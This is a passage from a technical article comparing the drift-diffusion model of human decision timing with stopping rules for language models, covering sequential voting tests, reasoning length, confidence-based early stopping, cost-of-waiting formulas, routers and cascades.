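If the model is right, telling people to hurry should lower their boundaries and leave the drift rate unchanged. Ratcliff and McKoon tested this with 14 students, who did some blocks of the dots task as fast as possible and others as accurately as possible. Instructions to be accurate lengthened median response times by 120–200 milliseconds but raised accuracy by at most 6 points. The model could fit these results, including the spread of response times, by changing only the boundary, which was about 39% higher under accuracy instructions.

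The fitted values show why the students gained so little. The next table shows what the simple formulas give for these values, assuming the customary noise of 0.1 and no variation between trials.

| Dots moving together | Accuracy, speed → accuracy instructions | Decision time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 90% → 96% | 0.21 → 0.34 |
| 5% | 58% → 62% | 0.29 → 0.57 |

On the hardest displays, extra care almost doubled the decision time for a gain of about 3 points.

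Later work suggests that instructions change more than the boundary. Tran, Scharth and colleagues (2019), in *Robustly Estimating the Marginal Likelihood for Cognitive Models via Importance Sampling*, reanalyzed data from 19 people who did the dots task under three levels of time pressure. They compared four versions of a related model that has a separate accumulator for each option, none of which let the drift rate change with time pressure. The best version let both the boundary and the non-decision time change, so people may also have seen the dots or pressed the key faster when hurrying.

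In *The Hare and the Tortoise*, a study of brightness judgments, Rae, Heathcote and colleagues (2014) found that emphasizing speed lowered both the amount of evidence people required (the boundary) and the quality of that evidence (the drift rate). Hurrying can therefore reduce accuracy more than the lower boundary alone would predict, and researchers who assume a constant drift rate will attribute the whole loss to the boundary.

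Differences between people also show why response time alone is a poor measure of ability. Across 18 data sets of 30–40 people each, Ratcliff and McKoon report that more accurate people had higher drift rates and slower people had higher boundaries, while accuracy and speed were not significantly correlated. Adults over 65 were slower than students mainly because they required more evidence. In most tasks, their drift rates were not significantly lower.

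All this evidence comes from very short decisions. Ratcliff and McKoon advise using the model only for single-step choices with mean response times below about 1 to 1.5 seconds, and not for reasoning tasks. *Modeling Response Times for Two-Choice Decisions* (Ratcliff and Rouder, 1998) suggests that much longer decisions probably involve several attempts.

### Boundaries that fall over time

A constant boundary is best when the person knows how strong the evidence is. If they do not, a total still near zero after a long time suggests that the evidence is weak and that waiting longer will help little.

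For example, suppose *s* = 1 and the drift rate comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the total is *x* after time *t*, the option it favors is right with probability Φ(|*x*|/√(1 + *t*)). A total of 1 therefore means a 76% chance of being right after 1 second but only 62% after 9 seconds. If the drift rate were known to be either 1 or −1, with equal probability, the same total would mean an 88% chance at any time.

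Fudenberg and colleagues derive the best policy for someone who is choosing between two goods of unknown value and loses a fixed amount of utility for each moment spent thinking. The boundary should fall towards zero, and after a long time *t* it should be roughly proportional to 1/*t*. A long deadlock suggests that the goods are about equally valuable, so choosing the better one matters little. They also prove that, for a given drift rate, later answers are less accurate if the boundary falls, equally accurate if it is constant, and more accurate if it rises.

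A deadline is another reason for the boundary to fall, because evidence that arrives after the deadline is useless. Some researchers instead propose an urgency signal, which grows with time and pushes the decision towards a boundary. Its effects can be very hard to distinguish from those of a falling boundary.

It is still unclear how often people lower their boundaries during a decision. A constant boundary usually produces many fairly quick responses and a long tail of slow ones, which a falling boundary can cut off. Monkeys in one well-known dots experiment had a nearly symmetrical distribution of response times, which the standard model does not fit. Students tested by Ratcliff and McKoon had the usual long tail in a very similar task. Even a clearly falling boundary would not show that people stop at the best moment, because any boundary is optimal for some penalty on time, as Fudenberg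 and colleagues prove.

### More than two options

With two options, evidence for one is evidence against the other, so a single total is enough. With more options, a person needs a total for each and a rule for comparing them. A good rule is to stop and choose the leading option once it is far enough ahead of the runner-up, which is close to optimal when the required accuracy is very high.

With more options, the same lead makes the leading option less likely to be correct. Suppose all the options are equally likely at first and the leader is ahead of each of the others by 2 in log odds. The leader is correct with probability 1/(1 + (*n* − 1)*e*⁻²), where *n* is the number of options. That is 88% with two options, 71% with four and 45% with ten. Keeping accuracy at 88% requires a lead of 2 + ln(*n* − 1), which is about 3.1 with four options and 4.2 with ten.

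## When a language model should stop, compared with drift-diffusion

The drift-diffusion model fits language models best when a product samples several answers to a question and counts how often each one appears. Each sample is a piece of evidence, and the product can stop sampling once one answer is far enough ahead. The drift-diffusion model fits deliberation much less well, because each reasoning step depends on the steps before it.

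### Stopping when one answer leads

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each sample is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. A simple stopping rule returns an answer as soon as it leads the other by *k* votes. The lead moves up or down by one with each sample, like the glimpses of moving dots, so

accuracy = 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ),

average number of samples = *k*(2 × accuracy − 1) / (2*p* − 1).

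When *p* is exactly 50%, the average is *k*².

| Chance that one sample is right | Accuracy, lead of 3 | Samples | Accuracy, lead of 5 | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.9% | 3.7 | over 99.9% | 6.2 |
| 60% | 77% | 8.1 | 88% | 19.2 |
| 50% | 50% | 9 | 50% | 25 |
| 40% | 23% | 8.1 | 12% | 19.2 |
| 10% | 0.1% | 3.7 | under 0.1% | 6.2 |

In drift-diffusion terms, the required lead is the boundary, and the gap between the two answers' probabilities is the drift rate. A model that is right 10% of the time reaches the required lead as quickly as one that is right 90% of the time, so quick agreement is no evidence that the answer is true. If the model gives the wrong answer more often than the right one, requiring a larger lead makes the final answer more likely to be wrong.

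This rule always returns an answer, even when the model is only guessing. A product that can abstain also needs a limit on the number of samples. For example, it could take three samples, take two more if they disagree, and abstain if neither answer then leads by three. At *p* = 50%, this gives wrong answers to 22% of questions instead of 50%. At *p* = 90% it still answers 93% correctly, but at *p* = 10% it gets 93% wrong.

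A person watching dots answers sooner when they need less evidence, but a language model whose samples can run in parallel may not. At *p* = 60%, a fixed vote of 13 samples matches the 77% accuracy of the lead-of-3 rule, and all 13 can be requested at once. The lead-of-3 rule needs only about 8 samples on average, but the early ones must finish before the product can tell whether more are needed. Even if each round requests just enough samples for the lead to reach 3, the rule takes 3.6 rounds on average. It therefore uses about 40% less compute than the fixed vote but more than triples the wait, unless the server is so busy that the 13 samples would have to queue.

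### Adaptive-Consistency and ConSol

*Let's Sample Step by Step* (Aggarwal, Madaan et al., 2023) presents Adaptive-Consistency, the best-known rule for deciding when to stop sampling answers. After each sample, the method estimates how likely it is that the model gives the leading answer more often than the runner-up. If the leader has *v*₁ votes and the runner-up *v*₂, and every split between them was equally plausible beforehand, the leader's true share of their combined votes has a Beta(*v*₁ + 1, *v*₂ + 1) distribution. Sampling stops when this share has a more than 95% probability of exceeding one half, or after 40 samples.

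Across three models and 17 sets of reasoning and programming problems, the method needed 3.3 times fewer samples on average than a vote over a fixed number of samples, and accuracy fell by less than 0.1%. The reduction depended on how consistent the model was. GPT-3.5-turbo needed 10 samples on average, while the weaker Vicuna-13B needed about 22.

*CONSOL* (Lee, Qi and colleagues, 2025) applied Wald's sequential test directly. Lee, Qi and colleagues objected that checking a 95% criterion after every sample makes a false leader more likely to pass by chance. Their test compares the hypothesis that the top two answers are equally common with the hypothesis that the leader gets 50.01% of the two answers' combined votes. The table shows how much the test reduced token use compared with a fixed vote of 40 samples.

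| Test and model | Accuracy, vote of 40 | Accuracy, sequential test | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, o3-mini at low effort | 70.0% | 80.0% | 63.9% |
| AIME 2024, o3-mini at high effort | 96.7% | 96.7% | 84.5% |
| GPQA Diamond, o3-mini at low effort | 68.2% | 66.7% | 86.2% |
| GSM8K, GPT-4o mini | 94.2% | 93.5% | 88.6% |

The rise from 70% to 80% is only three problems out of 30. If the rise is not due to chance, it is probably because the sequential test could take up to 256 samples on hard problems.

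These savings come from settings far from those of a standard Wald test. Lee and colleagues accepted an almost 95% chance of missing a real leader, where 10% is usual. With that value, sampling stops once an answer leads by three votes. In one of their examples, it stopped after 63 samples, with nine votes for the leading answer and six each for three others. The leading answer was right, but it had only a seventh of the votes. Even if two answers were equally common, one would eventually lead by three, so the nominal 5% error rate does not describe the rule in practice.

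### Rules with a guarantee

Newer rules keep their promised error rate however often the product checks the count. They treat the votes as a series of bets. Imagine a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets a fraction *λ* of it on each vote between a target answer and a rival. The gambler's wealth becomes

(1 + *λ*)^(votes for the target) × (1 − *λ*)^(votes for the rival).

If the target is no more common than the rival, these bets don't make money on average, and a 1939 theorem by Ville shows that the wealth has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. A product that stops at $20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of wrongly declaring the target more common, even if it checks after every vote.

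The next table shows how many votes an answer needs against a single rival under each rule, calculated from the published settings. The bet uses *λ* = 0.5 and a limit of $20.

| Votes for the rival | ConSol | Adaptive-Consistency | Bet with a 5% guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| 5 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
| 10 | 13 | 19 | 25 |

The guarantee roughly doubles the number of votes needed when all votes agree. Under the last two rules, the required lead also grows as sampling continues, whereas the best boundary falls when waiting is penalized and the strength of the evidence is unknown. Both rules use a fixed confidence level and include no penalty for waiting.

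Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *CITE*, extended the betting method to questions with an unknown number of possible answers. Their rule tests whether an answer chosen in advance is the model's most common one. Besides winning the bet against the current runner-up, the answer must be common enough to rule out a more common one that hasn't appeared yet. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) describes a stricter rule, which requires one answer to get more than half of all the votes. A separate scoring model chooses the size of the bets. A poor scorer can make the rule slower but can't invalidate the guarantee. In tests, this rule was more accurate than CITE and used fewer tokens.

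A stopping rule can also need fewer samples if it uses more information from each one. At the end of its reasoning on a multiple-choice question, a model might give the four options probabilities of 26%, 43%, 21% and 10%. A vote records only the option the model happens to pick. Huang, Zhang and colleagues used the probabilities themselves, which removes part of the noise, and needed 46–96% fewer samples than rules that count answers. The reduction was largest when the top two options were close. The method needs access to the model's probabilities and a known list of options, so it suits a multiple-choice test better than an open question about a date.

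### What the guarantees cover

Ota and colleagues call their guarantee "distinct from answer correctness". If a model gives the same wrong birth year in nine samples out of ten, a rule of this kind will certify that year quickly and will have made no error by its own standard. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) makes the condition explicit. With *m* possible answers and *b* samples, the chance that a vote returns a wrong answer is at most

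(*m* − 1) exp(−*b*Δ²/2),

where Δ is the probability of the correct answer minus that of the most common wrong one. The bound holds only if Δ is positive, and nobody can tell from the votes whether it is.

The guarantees also assume independent samples. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe (2026), in *Realized versus Population Reliability*, examine what happens when samples aren't independent. To save compute, a product might generate the start of the reasoning once and sample several continuations. The continuations then share any mistake in the opening, so their agreement shows only which answer follows from that opening, not which answer the model would give most often if it started afresh.

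A similar problem arises when a tester uses results on single questions to make a claim about a whole class of questions. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe picked an answer to each AIME problem from a first batch of samples from Claude Haiku 4.5, then tested it on a second batch. On average, only about 42% of the second batch gave the chosen answer, so the model did not reliably favor one answer. Yet on 24% of the problems, the evidence crossed the threshold for certification. Those certificates may well be right about those problems, but they don't show whether the model is consistent on AIME problems in general. To learn that with a fixed number of samples, it is best to take one from each of many problems. On the easier GSM8K, the average was about 98%, so the claims about single problems agreed with the claim about the whole class.

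### Does reasoning length track human response time?

Deliberation has no separate samples to count. The usual argument for comparing it with human decisions is that models write more on problems that take people longer. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, de Varda and colleagues (2025) compared the number of tokens in a model's reasoning with people's response times on the same problems. Longer reasoning went with longer human times, both across problems within a task and across tasks. The preprint covered four kinds of reasoning and the published version seven, and five more open-weight models showed the pattern first found in DeepSeek-R1.

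Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, found the same on a new task. 120 people and eight models read the beginning and end of a short story and chose the more likely explanation of what happened in between. After controlling for text length, the correlation between reasoning tokens and human response times ranged from 0.23 to 0.55 across the seven reasoning models. It was 0.20 for DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model. DeepSeek-R1's correlation was 0.33, but the difference between the two could be due to chance, so the effect may not require special training for reasoning.

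Three critiques followed in 2026. Dujmović argued that a correlation in behavior does not show a shared mechanism. Vankov and colleagues found that raising reasoning effort hardly changed accuracy on five of six tasks, which would be odd if the extra tokens were necessary. Hu suggested that the reasoning text may be partly a performance and a poor record of how much computation was needed. De Varda and colleagues replied that the correlation is worth explaining whatever its mechanism, that the length of the text can be informative even if the text does not describe the model's computation faithfully, and that reasoning is linked to accuracy.

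The two sides disagree less than the exchange suggests, since the replies leave the mechanism open. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), which found a similar pattern in content moderation decisions, also warns against inferring a shared algorithm. Varying the effort doesn't help much to identify the mechanism. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) reports that the match with human times stays the same at different effort settings. A higher boundary could produce that result, because it makes every decision longer and leaves the hardest ones the slowest, but so could many other processes. For example, long multiplication takes both people and computers longer when the numbers have more digits, although it doesn't involve accumulating evidence up to a boundary.

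### Failed attempts at the same problem

A better test is to compare successful and failed attempts at the same problem. In the simplest drift-diffusion model, both take equally long. If the drift rate varies between attempts, the failures take longer.

Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, made this comparison with the data of de Varda and colleagues. The main task was 400 visual puzzles in which people edit a grid of colored squares. Across puzzles, the models' reasoning length again correlated with human time, though only at 0.16–0.30. On the same puzzle, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, whereas the estimates imply that the models' failed attempts were roughly 50% longer than their successful ones. On a test of intuitive reasoning, the models' failed attempts were about 39% longer, while the human difference was small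 enough to be due to chance.

On a third task, about relations between things, successful attempts were longer than failed ones for both people and models when Wang analyzed the groups separately. A combined analysis again found that the models' failed attempts were longer. Each model made only five to eight errors on this task, so it provides little evidence either way.

Some of the people who failed had probably given up. The median participant had made 16 edits to the grid in the quickest quarter of failed attempts, compared with 79 in the slowest quarter. The models did not show this pattern; their failed reasoning on the puzzles contained more expressions such as "wait" and "hmm", and on the third task it was more repetitive.

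The standard drift-diffusion model has no option to give up, so on this point the language models resemble it more than the people do. This resemblance doesn't make it the right account of either group. Psychologists recommend the model for decisions that take about a second, and the puzzles take far longer. The data also contain only one attempt per language model on each puzzle and don't show which human attempts came from the same person. Wang is therefore comparing different language models with each other and different people with each other, and the human result could arise simply because careful people are slower and more accurate.

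A product can use reasoning length to help predict errors. If a model has already reasoned for much longer than it usually does on similar questions, its answer is more likely to be wrong, and most of the waiting time may be going to questions the model will not get right.

### Counting letters

*Counting on Thinking* (Xue, Wilson and Xiong, 2026) tests language models on a task similar to the moving-dots task. The model receives 20 to 60 letters, one per turn of a conversation, and must identify which of two target letters, A or B, appeared more often. Keeping a running total that adds one for each A and subtracts one for each B solves the task perfectly, and this total is the same as the one in the drift-diffusion model with the noise removed.

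The seven models did not seem to keep such a total when they answered directly. Their answers were little better than guesses and depended mainly on the last few letters. When the models could reason first, they recounted the letters, and each position then had almost the same influence on the answer.

The length of the reasoning depended mostly on the number of letters. Weaker evidence, meaning a smaller majority for one letter, lengthened it much less. In the dots task, weak evidence is the main reason for a slow decision. The comparison is a little unfair, because a count is exact and anyone who has to be sure of the winner must go through nearly all the letters anyway. But it shows that a model can reason for longer simply because there is more to process. The same may apply to factual questions, where a long list of candidates could take many tokens to write out whether or not the model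 is uncertain.

Practice did not help either. Over ten games in one conversation, with feedback after each, the models' direct answers got worse and more confident.

In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) measured separately how well players gather evidence and how well they use it. A player has between 2 and 15 turns to press any of four buttons. One button shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%, and the player has to identify the 90% button. The best possible strategy succeeds in 68% of games. People succeeded in about 61%, roughly the same as the best model. High reasoning effort reduced losses from drawing the wrong conclusion by 10.9 percentage points, but reduced losses from pressing the wrong buttons by only 3.0 points. Because the number of turns was fixed, this gain can't come from waiting for more evidence. In drift-diffusion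 terms, reasoning acted more like a higher drift rate than a higher boundary.

### Stopping on confidence

A product with access to a model's reasoning as it appears can interrupt the model and ask for an answer. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2026), in *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics*, do this at each paragraph break or "Wait". They measure the model's confidence, *c*, as the average probability of the tokens in its provisional answer, and stop the reasoning if either of two conditions holds.

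The first condition is high confidence. The threshold starts at about 0.9 and rises slightly over the first two steps. The second is a lack of progress. A step counts as unstable if

2*cᵢ* − *cᵢ*₋₁ < 0.55,

where the left side is what the confidence would be at the next step if the latest change continued. A fall from 0.6 to 0.5 counts as unstable (0.4), and a rise from 0.4 to 0.5 does not (0.6). The method adds up the unstable steps, gives the early ones more weight, and stops when the sum reaches a limit.

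On mathematics and science problems, this cut the total tokens used by four open-weight models by 25–50% compared with letting them finish, at similar accuracy. Much of the saving came from stopping attempts that were unlikely to succeed. On AIME problems, Qwen3-4B wrote about 12,000 tokens when it was right and more than 25,000 when it was wrong. At 100 tokens a second, that is about two minutes for a right answer and over four for a wrong one. A rule that stops only when confidence is high can't end an attempt that stays uncertain.

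The second condition adds a rule for giving up, which the models lack. Hosseini and colleagues still make the language model answer when this condition is met. On factual questions, it would make more sense for it to abstain or start a search.

High confidence is the less trustworthy signal because confidence rose over time even in attempts that ended in a wrong answer. Right and wrong attempts were also easier to tell apart early on than later. This fits the confirmation bias seen in gpt-oss-20b, whose reasoning included made-up support for a guess.

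Unlike the drift-diffusion model, the rule also doesn't track the evidence for each option. The language model stops once confidence in its current answer, whatever it is, is high enough. This is closer to the single-boundary version of drift-diffusion, which *Knowing When to Move* (2026), a review of decisions in traffic, describes for actions such as braking. That version predicts only when someone will respond, because there is just one possible response.

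### How early answers settle

Stopping early loses little accuracy if the model's answer has already settled. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for that point by cutting off the reasoning after every sentence and making the model answer. With Qwen3-4B, the answer changed during the reasoning on only about a third of the questions. After the last change, the model wrote another 760 tokens on average, which would take 7.6 seconds at 100 tokens a second.

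The average hides large differences between tasks. The next table ignores changes that lasted less than a few sentences.

| Task for Qwen3-4B | Questions on which the answer never changed | Tokens after the last change |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a software tool | 99% | 856 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 67% | 867 |
| Writing a search query | 63% | 107 |
| Mathematics with a numeric answer | 24% | 1,193 |

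In mathematics, the reasoning usually changed the answer rather than justifying one the model had already reached. When the answer never changed, the model would have given the same one, right or wrong, without reasoning first.

Other studies find a similar surplus. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) reports that five models wrote 41–52% of their reasoning after first reaching their final answer. *Concise-9B* (2026) reports that the answer was fixed 56% of the way through the typical trace for a model trained to reason more briefly, compared with 36% for the comparison model. Training can therefore remove some of the surplus.

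These shares are upper limits on what a product can save, because nobody knows when the model changes its answer whether it will change it again. Datta and colleagues trained a small classifier on the model's internal states to predict whether the current answer would stay the same. It saved about 500 tokens per question on Qwen3-4B, with a loss of less than 2% in accuracy. *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (2026) found a simpler signal, the model's confidence, in 480 attempts at AIME problems. The more confident the model already was, the less it gained by continuing, and at high confidence it often continued even though it gained almost nothing.

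Some answers change late in the reasoning. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) tested whether models take "some" to mean "some but not all", as people often do in conversation, or in its literal sense. One model chose the conversational sense in 61.5% of cases after 128 tokens of reasoning, but in only 17.9% at the end. Stopping the model at 128 tokens would often have returned an interpretation that it later dropped.

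None of these studies tested recall of single facts. The closest comparison is the earlier finding that a few hundred tokens of thinking bring most of the gain on closed-book questions. This suggests that stopping early would reduce accuracy even less on such questions than in mathematics.

### What transfers from the drift-diffusion model

| Part of the model | Sampling several answers | Deliberation |
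|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Transfers, as the lead one answer needs | Partly, as a confidence threshold |
| Drift rate | Transfers, as the gap between the top two answers | No measured equivalent |
| Noise | Transfers if the samples are independent | Does not transfer |
| Limit on accuracy | Transfers | Similar limit, different causes |
| Proof that stopping at a boundary is best | Applies to the number of samples, not to the wait | Does not apply |

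A developer can set the boundary for sampled answers as a number, and its effects are easy to calculate if there are two likely answers. Reasoning effort controls the amount of text instead. Raising it makes a model think longer, but the model may write ten times as much without requiring any more evidence before it stops.

The drift rate for sampled answers depends on the model and the question, and its sign determines whether more samples help. When a model deliberates, a single useful fact can change its answer at once, so an average speed would describe very little of the process. The letter-counting and button experiments also suggest that reasoning changes how well a model uses evidence, whereas a longer decision in the drift-diffusion model only collects more evidence.

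The clearest difference is in how noise affects the result. When a model votes over 15 independent samples, an error in one sample changes only one vote and the others usually outweigh it, so drawing more samples averages out the noise. In a single long deliberation, an early error stays in the text and the later reasoning builds on it, so continuing can amplify the error. This is a reason to spend extra compute on a second attempt from scratch when the first has run long.

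The limit on accuracy in drift-diffusion applies almost exactly to language models, because a question on which the model's most common answer is right corresponds to a trial with positive drift. Accuracy also levels off in closed-book deliberation, but its limits there are what the model has stored and can recall.

Wald and Wolfowitz's proof assumes independent observations of known strength. Samples drawn from scratch are independent, but their strength is never quite known, because nobody knows beforehand how probable the model's most likely answer is. Even if both conditions held, the proof shows only that the stopping rule minimizes the number of samples. That suits someone who pays by the token, but someone who is mainly short of time does better with a fixed number of parallel samples and a deadline.

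## Choosing a time budget for a product

A longer wait is worthwhile if the mistakes it prevents would do more harm than the delay. A developer who can estimate, even roughly, the harm done by a mistake and by a second of waiting can compare a quick answer, a long deliberation and a search on the same scale.

### The expected cost of an answer

A correct answer costs the user only the wait, so

expected cost = *c* × hallucination rate + *a* × abstention rate + *w* × average wait,

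where *c* is the cost of a wrong answer, *a* the cost of an abstention and *w* the cost of a second of waiting. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, use the same sum and add the bill for running the model.

The next table shows an invented case with *c* = 10 and *a* = 1. The last three columns give the expected cost per question.

| Option | Correct / wrong / abstained | Wait in seconds | Waiting is free | *w* = 0.05 | *w* = 0.2 |
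|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant answer | 60 / 25 / 15 | 1 | 2.65 | 2.70 | 2.85 |
| Short thinking | 70 / 22 / 8 | 6 | 2.28 | 2.58 | 3.48 |
| Long thinking | 71 / 26 / 3 | 40 | 2.63 | 4.63 | 10.63 |
| Search | 85 / 7 / 8 | 20 | 0.78 | 1.78 | 4.78 |

Search beats the instant answer if 0.78 + 20*w* is less than 2.65 + *w*, where *w* is the penalty for each second of waiting. This holds when *w* is below about 0.098. Above that, the instant answer is best. Long thinking has the second-highest accuracy but is never the best choice. Even with no penalty for waiting, it does worse than short thinking because it gives wrong answers where short thinking abstains.

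Without search, short thinking is the best option as long as the penalty for each second of response time is below 0.074. With search, it is best only if the penalty for errors is small. For example, if a wrong answer is penalized no more than an abstention, short thinking is best when the penalty per second is between 0.011 and 0.020.

At the hourly wage that Sun and colleagues used, a second costs 0.93 cents. At that rate, if an abstention costs a tenth as much as a wrong answer, search is the best option when a wrong answer costs more than about 95 cents.

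The cost of an error is the hardest number to estimate. Zellinger and Thomson work it out for a medical diagnosis from US malpractice claims. They assume a cost of $500,000 per lawsuit, one lawsuit per 100,000 diagnoses, a real error behind two thirds of lawsuits, and an error in one diagnosis out of 100. That gives

$500,000 × (2/3 × 1/100,000) ÷ 1/100 ≈ $333 per error.

This estimate covers only the cost of lawsuits and leaves out the harm to patients who never sue, so it is probably far too low. But a rough figure may be enough, because the best option often stays the same over a wide range of costs.

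Zellinger and Thomson applied their formula to six models on hard mathematics problems. Reasoning models were generally the better choice if an error cost more than $10 and a minute of waiting cost no more than $5. If a minute of waiting cost $10, the error had to cost more than $100. They conclude that businesses should usually run the most powerful model available, since errors cost far more than computation. That advice suits mathematics better than factual questions answered from memory, because reasoning prevents many errors in mathematics but long thinking can add errors to factual answers.

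Assuming that every second of delay costs the same amount is a simplification. Zellinger and Thomson contrast medical note-taking, where a minute's delay might cost $1, with an online shop, where every extra tenth of a second drives customers away. If users leave after a certain time, the developer should count late answers as abstentions instead.

### Routers

A single time budget for every question makes users wait on easy ones and gives the model too little time for hard ones. One alternative is a router, which reads each question and picks a model or an effort level before any model starts to answer. The router is usually a small model and adds little delay. *Ares* (2026) describes one that picks an effort level for each step of an agent's work, after first writing a rationale that is kept short to limit the delay.

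Routers have so far learned little about individual questions. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang et al., 2026) compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. The top five methods differed by only about 0.2 points on average, and even the best set-ups scored 10.6–29.4 points below a perfect router, which always picks a model that answers correctly if there is one. On one benchmark, the best routers got about 68% of the questions right, while at least one of the nine models was right on 83%. Lucky answers explain little of this gap, since about 93% of it remained when the researchers judged each model on ten samples instead of one.

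One of the leading routing methods finds similar past questions and picks the model that did best on them. Lu and colleagues conclude that routers mostly learn which models are good overall. Routers do badly on questions that only a few models get right, which made up 9–16% of the questions on four of the benchmarks but more than half of the gap. Ten times more training data, larger encoders and further tuning raised accuracy by an average of only 1.2 points.

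*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also found that several routing methods, including the commercial router OpenRouter, did no better than always using the single best model, though the researchers chose that model with hindsight. On questions that at most three of 20 small models answered correctly, two of the leading routers picked a correct model less than a quarter of the time.

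Both studies routed between models, but choosing an effort level is hard for the same reason. A router's only input is the question, and a question about a popular misconception looks just as easy as one the model will get right.

A router should be able to recognize when an error would be harmful more easily than it can predict whether the model will make one. For example, it can identify a question about a drug dose from the wording. If the penalty for a wrong answer in the invented case is 100 instead of 10, search is best until the penalty for each second of waiting reaches about 0.95. A product can therefore send every such high-stakes question to search.

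### Cascades

A cascade gets a quick answer first and switches to a slower method only if that answer looks uncertain. It usually measures uncertainty using the probability of the answer's tokens or a confidence level that the model outputs.

Suppose the product in the invented case uses a cascade: it starts with the instant answer and searches after every abstention and every low-confidence answer. Out of 100 questions, it escalates the 15 abstentions, 15 of the 25 wrong answers and 5 of the 60 right ones to search. These 35 questions are harder than average, so search gets 26 right and 4 wrong and abstains on 5. In total, the cascade gets 81 right and 14 wrong and abstains on 5, with an average wait of 8 seconds. Ten of the 14 errors are confident wrong answers that it never escalated. Its expected loss is 1.45 + 8*w*, where *w* is the penalty for each second of waiting, so it is the best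 option when *w* is between about 0.056 and 0.171.

*Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) compares cascades built from a pool of eight models with the best single model at the same cost. Two-model cascades were 2.1–8.2 points more accurate on average. On SimpleQA, the gain was 6.2–8.2 points, depending on the confidence score. Allowing more than two models rarely helped and never added more than 0.43 points.

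A confidence score can be good at spotting the first model's errors and still be a poor guide to escalation, because the second model may fail on the same questions. Bouchard derives a formula for how much a two-model cascade gains over escalating the same number of questions at random, averaged over all escalation rates:

gain = *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)(AUROC₁ − ½) − *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)(AUROC₂ − ½).

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the accuracies of the two models. AUROC₁ measures how well the first model's confidence score separates its own right answers from its wrong ones, and AUROC₂ measures how well the same confidence score separates the second model's right answers from its wrong ones. With accuracies of 60% and 80% and an AUROC₁ of 0.8, the gain is 7.2 points if the score contains no information about the second model (AUROC₂ = 0.5). The gain falls to 4.0 points if the score partly reflects difficulty that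 both models share (AUROC₂ = 0.7).

In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, Burleigh (2026) measured the latency of model cascades on 2,100 decisions about whether students' explanations met a criterion. In each cascade, a small model stated its confidence from 0 to 100 and passed uncertain cases to a large model from the same developer. The best cascade cut average latency by 61% compared with using the large model throughout. Its agreement with human experts, corrected for chance, was 0.802, against 0.819 for Claude Opus 4.6 alone and 0.783 for Claude Haiku 4.5 alone, so it closed about half of the small gap between the two models. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave only three different confidence values, all close to certainty, and no threshold for passing on cases brought its cascade up to the large model's level.

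### Confident errors

According to *Conformal Cascade* (2026), no confidence threshold can separate confident errors from easy questions. The paper proposes making a set of candidate answers for each question and calibrating the size of the sets on questions with known answers, so that the sets contain the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 95%. The cascade accepts an answer if it is the only candidate and escalates the question otherwise. This limits how many errors the cascade accepts, but only on average over questions like those used for calibration. It doesn't identify the confident errors, and the limit may not hold if users start asking different kinds of questions.

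Escalating more often does not necessarily help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined cascades in which a cheap model graded texts and a second model took over when the first was unsure. The errors both models made were most concentrated among the first model's most confident verdicts, so escalating a confident error would often have produced the same mistake after a longer wait. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), the most accurate judge went first and escalated its least confident verdicts. For three types of hallucination, accuracy peaked when it escalated 20–30% of its verdicts. For a fourth type, escalating any at all reduced accuracy.

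A larger model may have learned the same mistake as the smaller one, while a search can bring in evidence that neither model has. This favors escalating factual questions to search rather than to a larger model. Checking a random sample of the cascade's confident answers by search would also show how many errors it misses.

### Models that choose how long to think

Many current models decide for themselves how much to think. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes this as the default for Gemini. Anthropic says Claude weighs the complexity of each request and may answer a simple factual question without thinking. *HRBench* (2026) distinguishes this approach from using an external router and from starting the model in one mode and switching if its partial output triggers a change.

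To choose well, the model has to know something about its own memory. In the simplest case, where it never abstains, thinking for *t* more seconds is worthwhile if

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *c* > *w* × *t*,

where *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the chances of a right answer without and with the extra thinking. With *c* = 10 and *w* = 0.05, five seconds of thinking must raise the chance by more than 2.5 percentage points.

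The wording of a factual question is a poor guide to either probability. "Where was DeepMind founded?" is no simpler than asking when John Mylopoulos became a Fellow of AAAI, but the first answer appears far more often in training data. A model's uncertainty, even when detected correctly, gives only *p*₀. An unsure model may have stored the fact and need a little thinking to recall it, or it may never have learned the fact, in which case it should search or abstain. If the model is confidently wrong, its confidence won't signal that it needs to think longer.

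Bouchard's results suggest that predicting the benefit directly is not much easier. Some of the scores came from small models trained to predict the difference in correctness between the next model and the current one. On SimpleQA, these scores produced gains of 7.6–7.8 points, slightly less than the best simple confidence score. On TriviaQA, the best of them did slightly better than any score based on confidence alone. Earlier tests by Sun and colleagues, in which models chose their own effort no more reliably than chance, support the same conclusion.

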